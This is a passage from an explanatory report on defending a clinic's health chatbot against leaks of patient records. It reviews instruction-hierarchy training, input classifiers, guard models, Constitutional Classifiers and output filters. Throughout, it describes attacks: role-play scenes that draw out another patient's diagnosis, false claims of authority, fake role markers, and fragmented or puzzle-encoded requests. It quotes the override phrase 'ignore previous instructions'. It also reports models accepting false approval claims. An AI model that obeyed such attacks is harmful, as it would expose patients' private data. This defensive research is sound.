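The researchers trained the model to reproduce the desired responses and then used reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers people prefer. They compared it with a similar model trained without the hierarchy examples. Resistance to system message extraction improved by 63%, the largest gain. Resistance to password extraction also improved, although the training had included no such attacks. In one of these attacks, a message claimed that the chat was exempt from the usual security standards, that the user was authorised and that the chatbot must not break character. The comparison model revealed the password, while the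 model trained on the hierarchy examples refused. This attack resembles context embedding, but it is a single example that the researchers chose as an illustration.

Wallace and colleagues also tried writing the hierarchy into the system message, together with an order not to reveal passwords or other private information. This protected the untrained model far less than training did. In some tests, using both worked best.

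### How reliably models follow the ranking

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, tested the hierarchy with obvious conflicts between the system message and the user's request. For example, the system message might require at least ten sentences while the user asked for fewer than five. They chose formatting rules because software can check which one an answer follows. They tested six such pairs of rules on 100 writing tasks, once with each rule in the system message, for a total of 1,200 test items.

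The six models, all from 2024, followed a rule 75% to 91% of the time when it was the only one they were given. When the rules conflicted, the worst model obeyed the system message in an average of 9.6% of its answers, and the best in 45.8%. Adding a statement to the system message that the model must always follow the rule helped most models, but the highest rate was only 63.8%, for GPT-4o on the simpler prompts.

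These figures are weak evidence of how often a model would disclose a record, because a user might reasonably expect to decide the length of a blog post, and developers train models specifically to refuse harmful requests. Still, in this experiment, a higher position in the prompt did not reliably give an instruction priority in these models.

Newer results are better, though they come from a different test. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) covers seven categories of requirement and reports that models followed the higher-ranked instruction in 84.6% of conflicts between the system message and a user, and in 69.6% of conflicts between a user and text from a tool. The neighbour is a user, so the first figure is closer to the clinic's problem. At that rate, the model would still break the clinic's rule in about one conflict in seven. Stronger wording in the prompt helped some models more than others, so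 an operator needs to test its own rule on its own model and retest after an update.

A model can apply the ranking only if the text is labelled correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes attacks that imitate the markers of a higher-ranked message inside a tool's output, so that a model trained to rely on those markers gives the text more weight. An attacker could try typing the same markers into the clinic's chat window. The clinic's software should strip them from whatever users enter, which ordinary code can do without relying on the model.

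*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels instead of three and trains the model to favour a preferred answer over a rejected one by a certain margin. In its simplest form, the margin is proportional to the distance between the two conflicting levels, so a conflict between levels 1 and 5 requires four times the margin of one between levels 1 and 2. The trainer has to know which two instructions conflict to calculate the margin.

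### Stories that contain no conflict

That requirement exposes the main weakness of ranking as a defence against context embedding. If the neighbour tells the assistant to ignore its rule about other patients, his instruction openly conflicts with the clinic's, and the assistant follows the clinic's because it ranks higher. But he can ask for a scene at the reception desk without telling the assistant to break any rule. The assistant could obey both him and the clinic by inventing a patient, but ranking instructions does not determine whether it invents the details or takes them from real records.

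Ranking can protect the record only if the model first detects that one way of completing the story would break the clinic's rule. As an invented example, suppose the model detects this in 60% of such requests and then follows the rule in 95% of those cases. Ranking would protect the record in 57% of requests (0.60 × 0.95), and even perfect ranking would raise this only to 60%. Published tests give little idea of the real rates. In the main test by Geng and colleagues, models mentioned the conflict in 0.1% to 20.3% of their answers, even though the two rules directly contradicted each other. A model may detect a conflict without mentioning it, so these figures are not detection rates.

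Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that jailbreaks often do not conflict with a model's previous instructions. They left jailbreaks out of the training examples to see whether the protection would carry over, and resistance to them rose by more than 30%. This is some evidence that hierarchy training helps even without an open conflict. But the researchers put the jailbreak text in the system message, which has the highest rank, so a model that simply obeyed the ranking would have followed it. The improvement must have come from something else, perhaps a greater readiness to refuse text that looks like an attack. If so, the training may help less against a quiet scene in a clinic, which may not look like an attack.

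Another option is to read the hierarchy strictly. Wallace and colleagues define a request unrelated to the chatbot's task as misaligned, so an appointment assistant could refuse all fiction. This would stop the neighbour's scene and suit a chatbot that only moves bookings. It would not stop someone who falsely says he is arranging cover for Helen Brandt's doctor and needs to know how long her visit will take, because that request looks like appointment work.

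The ranking also does not determine whether the model may reveal the data. The appointment list reaches the model as retrieved text, at the bottom of the hierarchy. The model should therefore not obey any instruction hidden in the list, but the low rank does not forbid it from repeating the list.

An operator can reduce the problem by writing a rule that conflicts with more of these requests. For example, the neighbour's request for Helen Brandt's chart would clearly break a ban on using real patients' details in stories and role-plays. But any list of forbidden forms will have gaps, so it may be better to state whose data the assistant can use. The rule could allow it to give facts only from the logged-in patient's record, whatever form the answer takes. The results for ambient scribes support specific wording like this over a general appeal to privacy, although nobody in that study was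 trying to get around the rule.

### False claims of authority

An instruction's rank depends on the channel it comes through. If the neighbour types that he is Helen Brandt's doctor, his claim is still part of a user message, so a model that had learned the hierarchy perfectly would give it no more weight than any other user text.

The difficulty starts when the clinic's rule has an exception, such as allowing the assistant to discuss a patient with that patient's treating doctor. The neighbour's claim then appears to satisfy the rule rather than oppose it. In Lee and colleagues' tests, described earlier, three of five models often accepted a similar claim that their use of the identifier tool had been approved.

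Most research on how models respond to authority measures whether they agree with the user, not whether they disclose protected data. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) reports that models were generally more likely to abandon their first answer when the user challenging it claimed more expertise. However, *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) describes an experiment in which descriptions of the user's expertise changed agreement by no more than 4.4%. The paper suggests that models may discount such claims because anyone can make them, and that a recognised title attributed to a third person may carry more weight.

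The form of the claim seems to matter too. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), two models had to agree on an answer. Credentials alone had no clear effect on which one gave way, but instructions that named one model as senior and gave its judgement precedence had a large effect. If disclosure works similarly, a false statement about procedure could be more effective than a false job title, and operators should test for both.

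The clinic's software can put the identity of the logged-in account in the system message, so the model does not have to infer from the chat who the user is. The message can also include a rule that no statement in the chat changes that identity. The model might still not follow this rule, so the rule does not replace an access check before retrieval.

### Refusing too much, and training on medical examples

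Each of these measures can make the assistant refuse legitimate requests. The model that Wallace and colleagues trained followed harmless instructions almost as well as the comparison model in most tests. It did worse on ordinary questions about the system message and on harmless requests written in the style of known jailbreaks. The researchers had designed both sets of prompts to be difficult, and they expected no noticeable effect in typical use. For a health chatbot, though, typical use can include role-play, and the nurse who wants to rehearse with an invented patient may word her request much as the neighbour does.

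Safety fine-tuning on medical examples could in principle teach a model to tell these two users' requests apart, but general medical training does not seem to. In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, Google's Gemma 3 and its medical version, MedGemma, both failed in more than 90% of the privacy scenarios even with the privacy line. HuatuoGPT-o1, another medical model, was one of the two that failed in every scenario after the disguises.

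The same researchers propose using the conversations from their attacks as training examples, but warn that developers could overfit a model to those particular attacks. A small experiment by Geng and colleagues gives some support to this worry. They fine-tuned a version of Llama 3.1 8B on four of their six kinds of formatting conflict and tested it on the other two. The gains were inconsistent, even though the writing tasks were the same and the rules were simple. Similarly, training a model to refuse misdirected emails might teach it little about how to respond to scenes set at a reception desk.

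A better training set for the clinic would pair requests to refuse with similar requests to fulfil, as Wallace and colleagues did. One pair could ask for a scene that uses an entry from the appointment list, then for the same scene with a made-up patient. Another could ask the same question about a test result in a stranger's session and in the patient's own. Because the wording barely changes within a pair, the model would have to learn from where the data came from and who the user is. All the patients in these examples should be invented, because the model might memorise real patients' data.

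## Classifiers that check the user's message

An instruction hierarchy protects Helen Brandt's record only if the chatbot detects that answering a story would break the clinic's rule. An input classifier is a separate program that checks for this, and the clinic can add it without retraining the chatbot. A scene that draws the chatbot into role-play may also have less effect on a program that only sorts messages.

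### From message to decision

The clinic first has to decide how much of the conversation its software passes to the classifier. Passing only the newest message takes the least computation, but a message such as "yes, use the real one" can't be understood without the earlier turns. Passing the whole conversation takes more computation as the conversation grows. If all turns are the same length and the classifier rereads everything each time, it processes 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 turns' worth of text over a 20-turn conversation, instead of 20. Caching, which stores the results of earlier computation, avoids most of this repetition.

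The classifier returns a score *s*, usually between 0 and 1, and the software acts if the score reaches a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also stops more legitimate messages. If *s* were an accurate probability of an attack, a clinic could calculate the threshold from the harm each kind of mistake does. Blocking is worthwhile when *s* × (harm of a leak) exceeds (1 − *s*) × (harm of a wrongly blocked message). A clinic that considers a leak 99 times as bad as a wrongly blocked message would therefore set the threshold at 0.01. Scores are often poor estimates of probability, so developers usually run the classifier on a sample of ordinary messages and choose a threshold that blocks an acceptably small share of them.

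Besides blocking a message, the software can rewrite it, add a warning for the chatbot, or escalate it to a slower classifier or a member of staff. Escalation lets the clinic use a lower threshold, because a false alarm then takes some computing or staff time but the patient still gets an answer.

### Keyword rules and guard models

The simplest classifier is a list of forbidden words and patterns. It takes almost no computing power, and the clinic's staff can see exactly why it blocked a message. But the phrases that are easiest to list may also be the least useful to attackers. *An Audit and Analysis of LLM-Assisted Health Misinformation Jailbreaks Against LLMs* (Hussain, Zhao and Vincent, 2025) found that phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" mostly failed, while alternate identities and imaginary worlds worked well. The neighbour's scene at the reception desk need not contain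 any suspicious phrase. A rule against the word "story" would catch some versions of it, but would also block a patient who writes "long story short, the rash came back".

A guard model is a language model trained to label messages as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, uses a list of 14 kinds of harm, including privacy. A guard model can recognise an unsafe request even when it contains no words from a keyword list, but its labels depend on its training examples, and staff can't inspect it as they can a keyword list.

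### Compressing the prompt

Another approach is to remove the parts of a message that make an attack work and send the rest to the chatbot. Cai, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *RIB-Guard*, do this with a small language model that gives each token a probability of staying in the prompt. The software masks the other tokens. Ideally, the shortened prompt *X*ₛ would minimise

α *I*(*X*; *X*ₛ) + *H*(*Y* | *X*ₛ) + η *R*(*X*ₛ).

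The term *I*(*X*; *X*ₛ) measures how much information about the original prompt *X* remains in the shortened prompt *X*ₛ, so minimising it favours short prompts. *H*(*Y* | *X*ₛ) is the uncertainty about the desired safe answer *Y* given the shortened prompt, and it rises if the masking removes information needed for that answer. A separate small classifier estimates the remaining risk, *R*(*X*ₛ), and the weights α and η set the balance between the terms. The researchers could not compute these quantities directly for a model they could only query, so they trained the masking program by trial and error, rewarding it for low estimated risk, helpful answers to harmless questions and refusals of harmful ones.

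Masking helped Llama 2 much more than a 2023 version of GPT-4. Against PAIR, a method in which one model repeatedly rewrites a harmful request until another complies, masking reduced the attack's success rate from 67.5% to 12.9% on Llama 2, but only from 24.6% to 19.8% on GPT-4. The share of trivia questions answered fell by 1.5 percentage points for Llama 2 and 0.2 for GPT-4.

This method is appealing as a defence against context embedding. In one of Cai and colleagues' examples, the program masks the role-play instructions and leaves the harmful request exposed. If it did the same to the neighbour's message, the chatbot would receive only a request for Helen Brandt's chart, which the clinic's rule plainly forbids. But masking could also damage the nurse's request for a training scene with "an invented patient, not a real one" if the program masked the word "not". Cai and colleagues acknowledge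 that their program may handle negation badly. Even in their example of a harmless prompt, a question about why people confuse Australia's capital with Sydney, the program masks the word "why".

The tests used single messages in English, with no health data and no attacker who adapted to the masking. Trivia questions are also a lenient test of the masking's side effects, because most contain no background that the answer depends on, whereas patients' questions often do.

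### Guard models trained on requests for patient data

*Can Personal Health Information Be Secured in LLM?* (Kang, Kim and Cho, 2025) reports the closest test to the clinic's problem, although most of the paper is about extracting diagnoses from models trained on patient records. To train and test a defence, the researchers built MediRed, a set of 1,000 prompts that ask for a named person's health information. They defined eight types of request, wrote templates for each, used GPT-4 to generate variations, and checked these by hand. They then fine-tuned three versions of Llama Guard on 800 of the prompts and tested them on the other 200.

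The test for false positives used questions from two medical question-and-answer collections, Wikidoc and MedQuAD. The table shows the results before and after fine-tuning. Its false-positive rates are converted from the paper's figures for correctly accepted questions.

| Guard model | Attacks detected | False positives, Wikidoc | False positives, MedQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 8B | 70% → 85% | 4.8% → 5.4% | 3.7% → 2.3% |
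| Llama Guard 3 1B | 39% → 45% | 44.8% → 42.6% | 44.8% → 45.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 37% → 58% | 0.5% → 2.1% | 3.3% → 5.9% |

Kang and colleagues report that fine-tuning improved detection by up to 56%, the relative gain for Llama Guard 3 8B. That model's detection rate rose by 21 percentage points, but it still missed 84 of the 200 test prompts. The small 1B model flagged ordinary medical questions about as often as attacks, so it is of no practical use here. Llama Guard 2 is older but was the best of the three both before and after fine-tuning, so a clinic should not assume that a newer guard model is better at this task.

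The test set consists mainly of direct questions, orders and appeals. Two of the eight types, role-play and simulated scenarios, involve some pretence, but the paper's examples of them are only one sentence long. In the role-play example, the user asks the model to imagine being the patient's physician and describe its concerns. In the simulated scenario, the user asks the model to confirm a medical evaluation because of a change of protocol. Both fit the definition of context embedding, but neither has a plot or dialogue to hide the request. MediRed therefore covers health data and a defence, but covers context embedding only in this brief form.

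Before fine-tuning, the guard models had particular difficulty with prompts that assigned a role. The researchers break down the results by prompt type only for these untuned models, so it is unclear how much fine-tuning helped with role-play. GPT-4 wrote the training and test prompts from the same templates, so the overall gain may overstate the benefit against new kinds of request.

The false-positive figures don't cover patients' questions about their own results, which are the messages that matter most to a clinic. The Wikidoc and MedQuAD questions are about diseases in general, such as who is at risk of a parasitic infection, while MediRed's prompts are about a named person. A guard model could therefore do well on this test by learning to flag any medical question that contains a name. It would then block a patient such as Helen Brandt when she gives her full name and asks about her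 own result, and the test would not detect the error.

### Pressure over several turns

*MultiTurnPSB* tests an input classifier on longer conversations, but for harmful medical advice rather than data disclosure. Each of the 466 conversations opened with a question from an existing safety test. GPT-4o-mini, as the attacker, then wrote three follow-up messages in response to the chatbot's answers. Without a classifier, the chatbot, GPT-4.1-mini with no system prompt, gave unsafe answers to 34.8% of the opening questions and 78.8% of the fourth messages.

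The researchers also used GPT-4.1-mini as the classifier. They instructed it to ignore urgency, claims of authority and role-play, and to label each message as benign or as one of five kinds of harm. If the label was a kind of harm, the software prefixed the message with a tag containing the name of the risk and instructions for responding. With these tags, the share of unsafe answers to the fourth message fell from 78.8% to 26.6%.

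The classifier did this even though it chose the correct category only 48.5% of the time by the fourth message, down from 95.5% at the start. It mostly confused one kind of harm with another, and these messages still received a warning. The share of messages it labelled benign peaked at 7.1% for the second message and was only 1.5% for the fourth.

The chatbot's handling of the warning was therefore a bigger problem than detection. With tags, 46.1% of its answers to the second message were still unsafe. If the classifier missed about 7% of messages in this test too, most of the unsafe answers followed a message that it had correctly flagged. Blocking those messages would have prevented the answers, but the same classifier also flagged 45% of 100 harmless prompts. A classifier using Claude Sonnet flagged 16%. The harmless prompts came from XSTest and were designed to superficially resemble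 unsafe requests, so the rates for ordinary patient messages are probably lower. The XSTest rates may be more relevant to the nurse, whose legitimate role-play also resembles an attack.

The choice of chatbot made a larger difference than the classifier. With no classifier and against the same attacker, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave unsafe answers to the fourth message only 4.1% of the time.

The low miss rates may not hold for a story that develops gradually. In MultiTurnPSB, the opening question usually made the harmful subject clear, and that question stayed in the classifier's input at every later turn. The neighbour could start by asking for harmless help with a story set in a clinic, name a character after Helen Brandt several turns later, and only then ask for realistic details. A classifier that checks one message at a time might flag none of these messages. One that checks the whole conversation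 has a better chance of detecting the attempt, but it still has to infer the purpose from messages that each look harmless.

### Telling attacks from patients' own stories

Hussain and colleagues looked for differences in wording that a filter could use to tell attack prompts from real users' messages. Their study also concerns harmful content, specifically false claims about COVID-19, mpox and colloidal silver, an unproven remedy. GPT-3.5 wrote 109 attack prompts, and the researchers compared 96 of them with 96 messages on the same topics from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

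The attack prompts had a more varied vocabulary than the real messages and referred more often to citations and primary sources. They also often included verbs that demand agreement, such as "confirm", "prove" and "verify", while the real messages more often contained ordinary verbs such as "have", "use" and "help". Hussain and colleagues regard these differences as strong signals for filtering.

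The researchers did not train a filter to test this. The accuracies of 86.5% to 99.3% in the paper are for programs that sorted chatbot answers and Reddit posts. The difference in vocabulary may also be partly due to length. The researchers divided the number of different words by the total number of words, a ratio that tends to fall as texts get longer, and the real messages were on average more than twice as long as the attack prompts. GPT-3.5 wrote all the attack prompts, so some of the other differences may reflect its style. An earlier study that they cite found the opposite pattern, with jailbreak prompts longer and less varied than harmless ones. A filter that relied on either pattern could fail against attacks that followed the other.

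"Imagine" was also common in the attack prompts, and the nurse could naturally begin her request with it. Patients' own accounts may cause similar mistakes. When Hussain and colleagues used Google's Gemini to look for misinformation in health forum posts, it wrongly flagged nine. Four described the writer's own experience with a medicine, and three were sarcastic. The task was different, but patients write to a clinic in much the same way. They may explain a symptom by describing an argument, an accident or what happened to a relative, and a classifier that associates stories with attacks would stop some of them from getting help.

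### Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented general system comes from Anthropic, which developed it to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For example, it permits explanations of high-school chemistry but restricts advice on purifying certain chemicals.

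A language model writes requests and answers for each category. The researchers create more examples by paraphrasing and translating these and by adding known jailbreak techniques. They also use a model to generate new attacks, including some that last several turns. They then fine-tune a language model on all of this and a large set of harmless messages to produce the input classifier. A separate classifier checks the chatbot's answers.

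A health company could use the same method with a constitution that restricts attempts to obtain another patient's details through fiction but permits role-play with invented patients. When attackers found a new approach, the company could add a category and generate new training examples. Sharma and colleagues found that listing permitted content was essential for limiting unnecessary refusals, which suggests that the nurse's request should be in the constitution from the start.

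An early version was tested by inviting 405 people to attack it, with rewards of up to $15,000. Over an estimated 3,000 hours or more, no participant found a method that obtained answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. This version refused too many legitimate requests to be practical. A later version blocked more than 95% of unfamiliar jailbreaks in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. The human test result therefore applies only to the early version, and the modest increases in refusals and computation only to the later one.

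Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a successor to the older system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Their testers had found ways around the older system, such as splitting a request into fragments and scattering them through a long text for the model to reassemble. The input classifier often missed the fragments, and the model's answer could be worded so that it looked harmless without the question. The researchers replaced the input classifier with an "exchange classifier", which checks the user's message first, then checks the message and answer together as the model writes. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the older system and two in 226,000 queries to the new one. The rate roughly halved, although two cases are too few for a precise comparison.

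The exchange classifier used about 50% more computation than the older system. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this with a cascade, in which a small classifier checks every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones, about 10%, to a larger classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a formula that uses numbers the chatbot has already computed. If *h* is the list of those numbers at some point in the text, the probe estimates the probability of harm as σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1.

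This version flagged 0.05% of real traffic and required less than one-fortieth of the exchange classifier's computation. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found one method that drew detailed answers to all eight target questions. Expert testers outside the reward programme had found such a method against an earlier cascade without probes, using automated tools and substantial effort. A clinic that rents its model through an outside company's interface usually can't see the numbers that a probe needs, so it would depend on the company to provide the probe.

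None of these tests involved health records, and their measure of success suits weapons better than privacy. Someone trying to make a weapon needs detailed, reliable answers to many questions, so a defence can let some information through and still succeed. Participants extracted some harmful information from the 2025 prototype. The neighbour needs only one fact, Helen Brandt's result, so a system that blocked most of his attempts would still have failed if a single story contained it.

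### A thousand false alarms

A classifier's alarms are more often false when attacks are rarer. Suppose a classifier detects 95% of attacks, has a false-positive rate of 1%, and checks 100,000 messages, 20 of which are attacks. It catches 19 attacks and wrongly flags about 1,000 of the 99,980 legitimate messages, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real.

In general, if a share π of messages are attacks, and the classifier detects a share *d* of them with a false-positive rate of *f*, the share of alarms that are real is π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*). When π is this small, the result depends mainly on *f*. Perfect detection would raise the number of true alarms only from 19 to 20, while a lower false-positive rate could greatly reduce the workload.

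| False-positive rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | about 5,000 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 19 | about 1,000 | 1.9% |
| 0.1% | 19 | about 100 | 16% |
| 0.05% | 19 | about 50 | 28% |

If its results on MediRed and MedQuAD held for these messages, the fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 8B would catch about 12 of the 20 attacks and wrongly flag about 5,900 messages, which is worse than any row in the table. The rate in the last row matches the share of traffic that Anthropic's newest system flagged, but that system looks for weapons content, which ordinary users seldom discuss. Patients routinely discuss test results with a clinic's assistant, so classifying their messages is harder.

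If a member of the clinic's staff took one minute to review each flagged message, 1,000 false alarms would take nearly 17 hours. Blocking the messages automatically would save that time but leave 1,000 patients without an answer. A second, more accurate classifier could dismiss most of the false alarms, provided it does not make the same mistakes as the first.

A small test can't establish a false-positive rate as low as 0.1%. Even if a classifier wrongly flagged none of 100 harmless messages, its actual false-positive rate could still be about 3%. A clinic would need to test the classifier on thousands of its own legitimate messages, including role-plays and long personal accounts, before relying on the 0.1% figure.

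### Unfamiliar languages and a theoretical limit

Cai and colleagues and MultiTurnPSB tested only English. Sharma and colleagues included translations in their training data, which should help. A clinic with many Spanish- or Vietnamese-speaking patients would still need to measure detection and false positives in those languages. Operators often choose a guard model much smaller than the chatbot to save money. The chatbot may then be able to process a request in a language, dialect or unusual kind of fiction that the guard handles poorly.

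*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows in theory that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, filtering prompts or answers separately from the model can require more computation than any practical filter could perform. These assume that certain problems have no fast solution, which is unproven, but much of modern encryption relies on it.

In a simplified example, an attacker locks a request inside a puzzle that takes a minute of computing to solve, then asks the chatbot to solve it and follow the instructions inside. A filter with only a second of computing can't tell this puzzle from one that contains a harmless message. Blocking all such puzzles would block the harmless ones too. A filter with as much computing power as the chatbot could solve the puzzle, but it would add substantially to the computing the system needs.

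The argument applies only to filters that have no access to the model's internal workings, so it does not cover Anthropic's linear probes. It is also a worst-case argument and does not estimate how often a filter would miss an ordinary story. The neighbour's scene is in plain English, and no cryptographic barrier prevents a classifier from recognising it. The result does rule out a general guarantee that an efficient outside filter will catch every harmful prompt.

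### The same words from different people

Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them, so a classifier can look for the subject. Whether it is safe to disclose a medical record also depends on who is asking. If Helen Brandt and her neighbour both type "What is Helen Brandt's appointment for?", a classifier that receives only the message gives them the same score. Any threshold will either block Helen or let her neighbour through.

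The clinic's software can give the classifier the name on the logged-in account. Ordinary code could then flag any message that names a different patient, which would stop the neighbour's direct question and the simplest version of his story. But he could ask about "the woman with the 10:40 appointment" instead. The check would also flag messages about Helen from her adult daughter, who may have permission to manage her bookings. To judge these cases correctly, the classifier would need the appointment list and a record of who may act for whom. The software could use the same information to keep Helen's entry out of the neighbour's session.

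The classifier also has to classify the message before the chatbot replies, so it can't detect whether a scene at the reception desk will contain an invented diagnosis or Helen Brandt's real one.

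## Filters that check the chatbot's answer

An output filter runs after the chatbot has written its answer, so it can check whether the scene at the reception desk contains Helen Brandt's real diagnosis. It checks only the answer, so it doesn't have to detect that the story is a trick.

Suppose the neighbour's request has worked, and the clinic's assistant has used Helen's entry in the appointment list to write the scene. The scene could take three forms:

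- The receptionist reads out Helen Brandt's name and her positive hepatitis C test.
- The patient's name is now Ellen Brown, but the diagnosis and the 10:40 appointment are Helen's.
- The neighbour writes a character who asks whether Helen's test was for hepatitis C, and the assistant adds only that the receptionist nods.

Four kinds of filter could check these scenes, and each needs different information to do so.

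### Matching known secrets

The simplest filter compares the answer with a list of text that must not appear. *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a version that protects system prompts by sending a stock refusal if the answer contains the whole prompt, or any run of words from it longer than a set limit.

*Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023) tested a filter that returned an empty answer whenever the chatbot's answer contained five consecutive words from the hidden prompt. Against an attack that relied on word-for-word repetition, the filter cut the success rate to zero on three models, including GPT-4. But an attacker could instead ask the chatbot to alter the text in a reversible way. More capable models followed such instructions better, so the filter protected them less. On the smallest model, Alpaca-7B, the filter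 stopped almost every attempt.

*PSM* (2025) tested the same kind of filter on three other models. Attacks succeeded 3% to 18% of the time with a general set of extraction prompts, and 11% to 48% of the time with a set that used other languages more. Neither study involved stories or health data.

A diagnosis is also much shorter than a system prompt. The reason for Helen's visit, "discussing a positive hepatitis C test", is six words long, so a five-word rule would catch a full copy but miss "she has hepatitis C". Adding "Helen Brandt" to the clinic's list would stop the first scene, and adding "hepatitis C" would also stop the second. But the filter would then block answers to every general question about hepatitis C and to Helen's questions about herself. The nod contains nothing that a list could match.

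### Recognising names and other identifiers

Another filter looks for types of information instead of particular strings. Hospitals have long used such tools to de-identify clinical notes, which means removing the names, addresses, dates and other identifiers that HIPAA's "Safe Harbor" method lists. Some use dictionaries and patterns, and others use trained models. The clinic could run one on every answer without giving it a list of patients.

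The accuracy of these tools varies. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a trained model that found only 39% of the names in a set of nursing notes from outside its training data, while dictionary tools found 97%. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) reports that de-identification systems and the reference labels used to score them both miss some identifiers, so a good score may hide shared errors. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) reports that de-identification works less well for some demographic groups than for others. All of this evidence comes from clinical notes, and identifiers could be harder to detect in story dialogue, which uses nicknames and first names.

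Even a perfect recogniser would do little for Helen. In the first scene, it would remove her name but leave the hepatitis C test, and the neighbour, having asked about her by name, would know whose result it was. Removing "Ellen Brown" from the second scene would make no difference, and the third has no identifier to remove. This type of filter protects Helen from a stranger who comes across the text, but not from the person who asked for it.

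A strict filter would also get in the way of ordinary use. Safe Harbor treats any date more specific than a year as an identifier if it relates to a patient, so the filter would delete the date of the user's own booking. It would delete the name of the nurse's invented patient too, because the recogniser can't tell an invented person from a real one. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025) warns that incorrect de-identification can change clinically relevant facts. For example, a tool that mistook "Parkinson" for a surname would delete part of a diagnosis.

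### A second model as judge

A second language model can check the answer against a written policy. It can recognise protected data that has been paraphrased or translated, but only if it has enough information. Without Helen's record, the first two scenes look like ordinary hospital fiction, so the second model would have to let them through or block the nurse's scene as well. It also needs the neighbour's message to interpret the nod.

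*Enhancing Guardrails for Safe and Secure Healthcare AI* (Gangavarapu, 2024) describes a system for medical chatbots that checks both the user's message and the answer. It extracts medical terms from the answer, looks them up in a medical knowledge base and tells the chatbot to correct any it can't find. NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit from Nvidia, then checks for disallowed content and breaches of privacy law. But the tests measured whether the system caught invented medical facts, not whether it stopped disclosures. An accuracy check can't stop the chatbot from disclosing Helen's hepatitis C diagnosis, because the disease is real and the diagnosis is correct.

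### Comparing the answer with the user's own records

The last kind of filter uses the user's login to determine which records they may see. It compares each personal fact in the answer with those records and blocks facts that come from any other record. The filter needs the user's identity, an up-to-date list of permissions and a copy of every record in the assistant's context.

This is the only one of the four that can easily let Helen read her own result while keeping it from her neighbour. It can also stop the second scene, because the diagnosis and appointment time match Helen's entry whatever name the patient has. To stop the third, the software would have to combine the question and the nod into a statement, such as "Helen's test was for hepatitis C", and compare that with her record.

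A match on the diagnosis alone could be a coincidence, but a matching appointment time in the same scene would be much stronger evidence of copying. The permissions may also be wrong, for instance if the clinic forgot to record that Helen's daughter manages her bookings. And a filter that holds other patients' records is another place those records can leak from.

### Patients who can be identified without a name

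In *MedPriv-Bench*, Guan, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied what they call contextual leakage, where an answer contains no explicit identifiers but its combination of medical details could still identify the patient. For example, a rare diagnosis, an occupation and the date of an accident might together fit only one person in a town.

One study used 805 test cases built from published case reports. For each case, one language model invented sensitive facts, such as heavy drinking, a psychiatric condition, homelessness or a prominent job, and wrote them into the patient's notes. A second model wrote a clinical question that didn't ask for those facts directly but that a chatbot could answer better by using them. A third wrote a reference answer. The chatbots received the notes and the question, and a model graded the usefulness of their answers from 0 to 5.

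The researchers measured leakage with a small model trained to detect whether one text implies another. They used it to compare each answer with each invented fact, and counted the answer as a leak if it implied at least one of them. They ran every chatbot with and without an instruction to protect the patient's privacy.

| Model | Answers with a leak, no instruction | Answers with a leak, privacy instruction | Usefulness, without → with instruction |
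|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 58.4% | 39.4% | 4.91 → 4.87 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.1% | 31.2% | 4.70 → 4.60 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.7% | 50.2% | 4.16 → 4.32 |
| Llama 3 70B | 46.8% | 37.4% | 4.19 → 4.05 |
| Qwen-Max | 44.8% | 39.6% | 4.54 → 4.48 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8% | 42.5% | 4.72 → 4.62 |
| Med42-v2 8B | 54.0% | 48.3% | 3.86 → 3.70 |
| Med42-v2 70B | 31.1% | 29.8% | 4.54 → 4.59 |

The privacy instruction lowered usefulness by at most 0.16 points, and two models became more useful with it, although Guan and colleagues describe the trade-off between privacy and usefulness as pervasive. The trade-off is clearer when answers must be short. With the privacy instruction and a limit of 100 words, GPT-5-mini leaked in 5.7% of its answers instead of 39.4%, and its usefulness fell from 4.87 to 4.57.

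The study covers health data and a written rule, but not stories, attackers or output filters. It also counts sensitive facts without testing whether anyone could identify the patient from them. Some of the "leaks" might be proper disclosures, since a nurse planning a discharge may need to know that the patient is homeless.

The judge model that detected the leaks could also serve as an output filter. The researchers compared it with human judgements on 350 answers and report a sensitivity of 67.2%, which would mean that it found about two thirds of the leaks. But the rates for the individual models imply that it flagged 95 of the 111 answers in which people found a leak (86%) and 48 of the 239 in which they found none (20%). About a third of its alarms would therefore be false, and a 20% false positive rate would be far too high in a clinic where almost every user is legitimate.

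In *PrivMeSA*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured more directly whether patients could be identified. In their set-up, a hospital's own model handles an emergency visit and consults more capable models outside the hospital. Another model, acting as the attacker, extracts details such as age, sex and symptoms from the outgoing messages. The researchers then count how many patients in a registry of 205,504 match all of those details. If ten or fewer match, they treat the patient as identifiable. For patients with several visits, they also count how many people match the details from every visit.

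| Protection | Local model | Identifiable from one visit | Identifiable from linked visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy instruction | Gemma 4 12B | 48% | 92% |
| Privacy instruction | Granite 4.2 8B | 74% | 99% |
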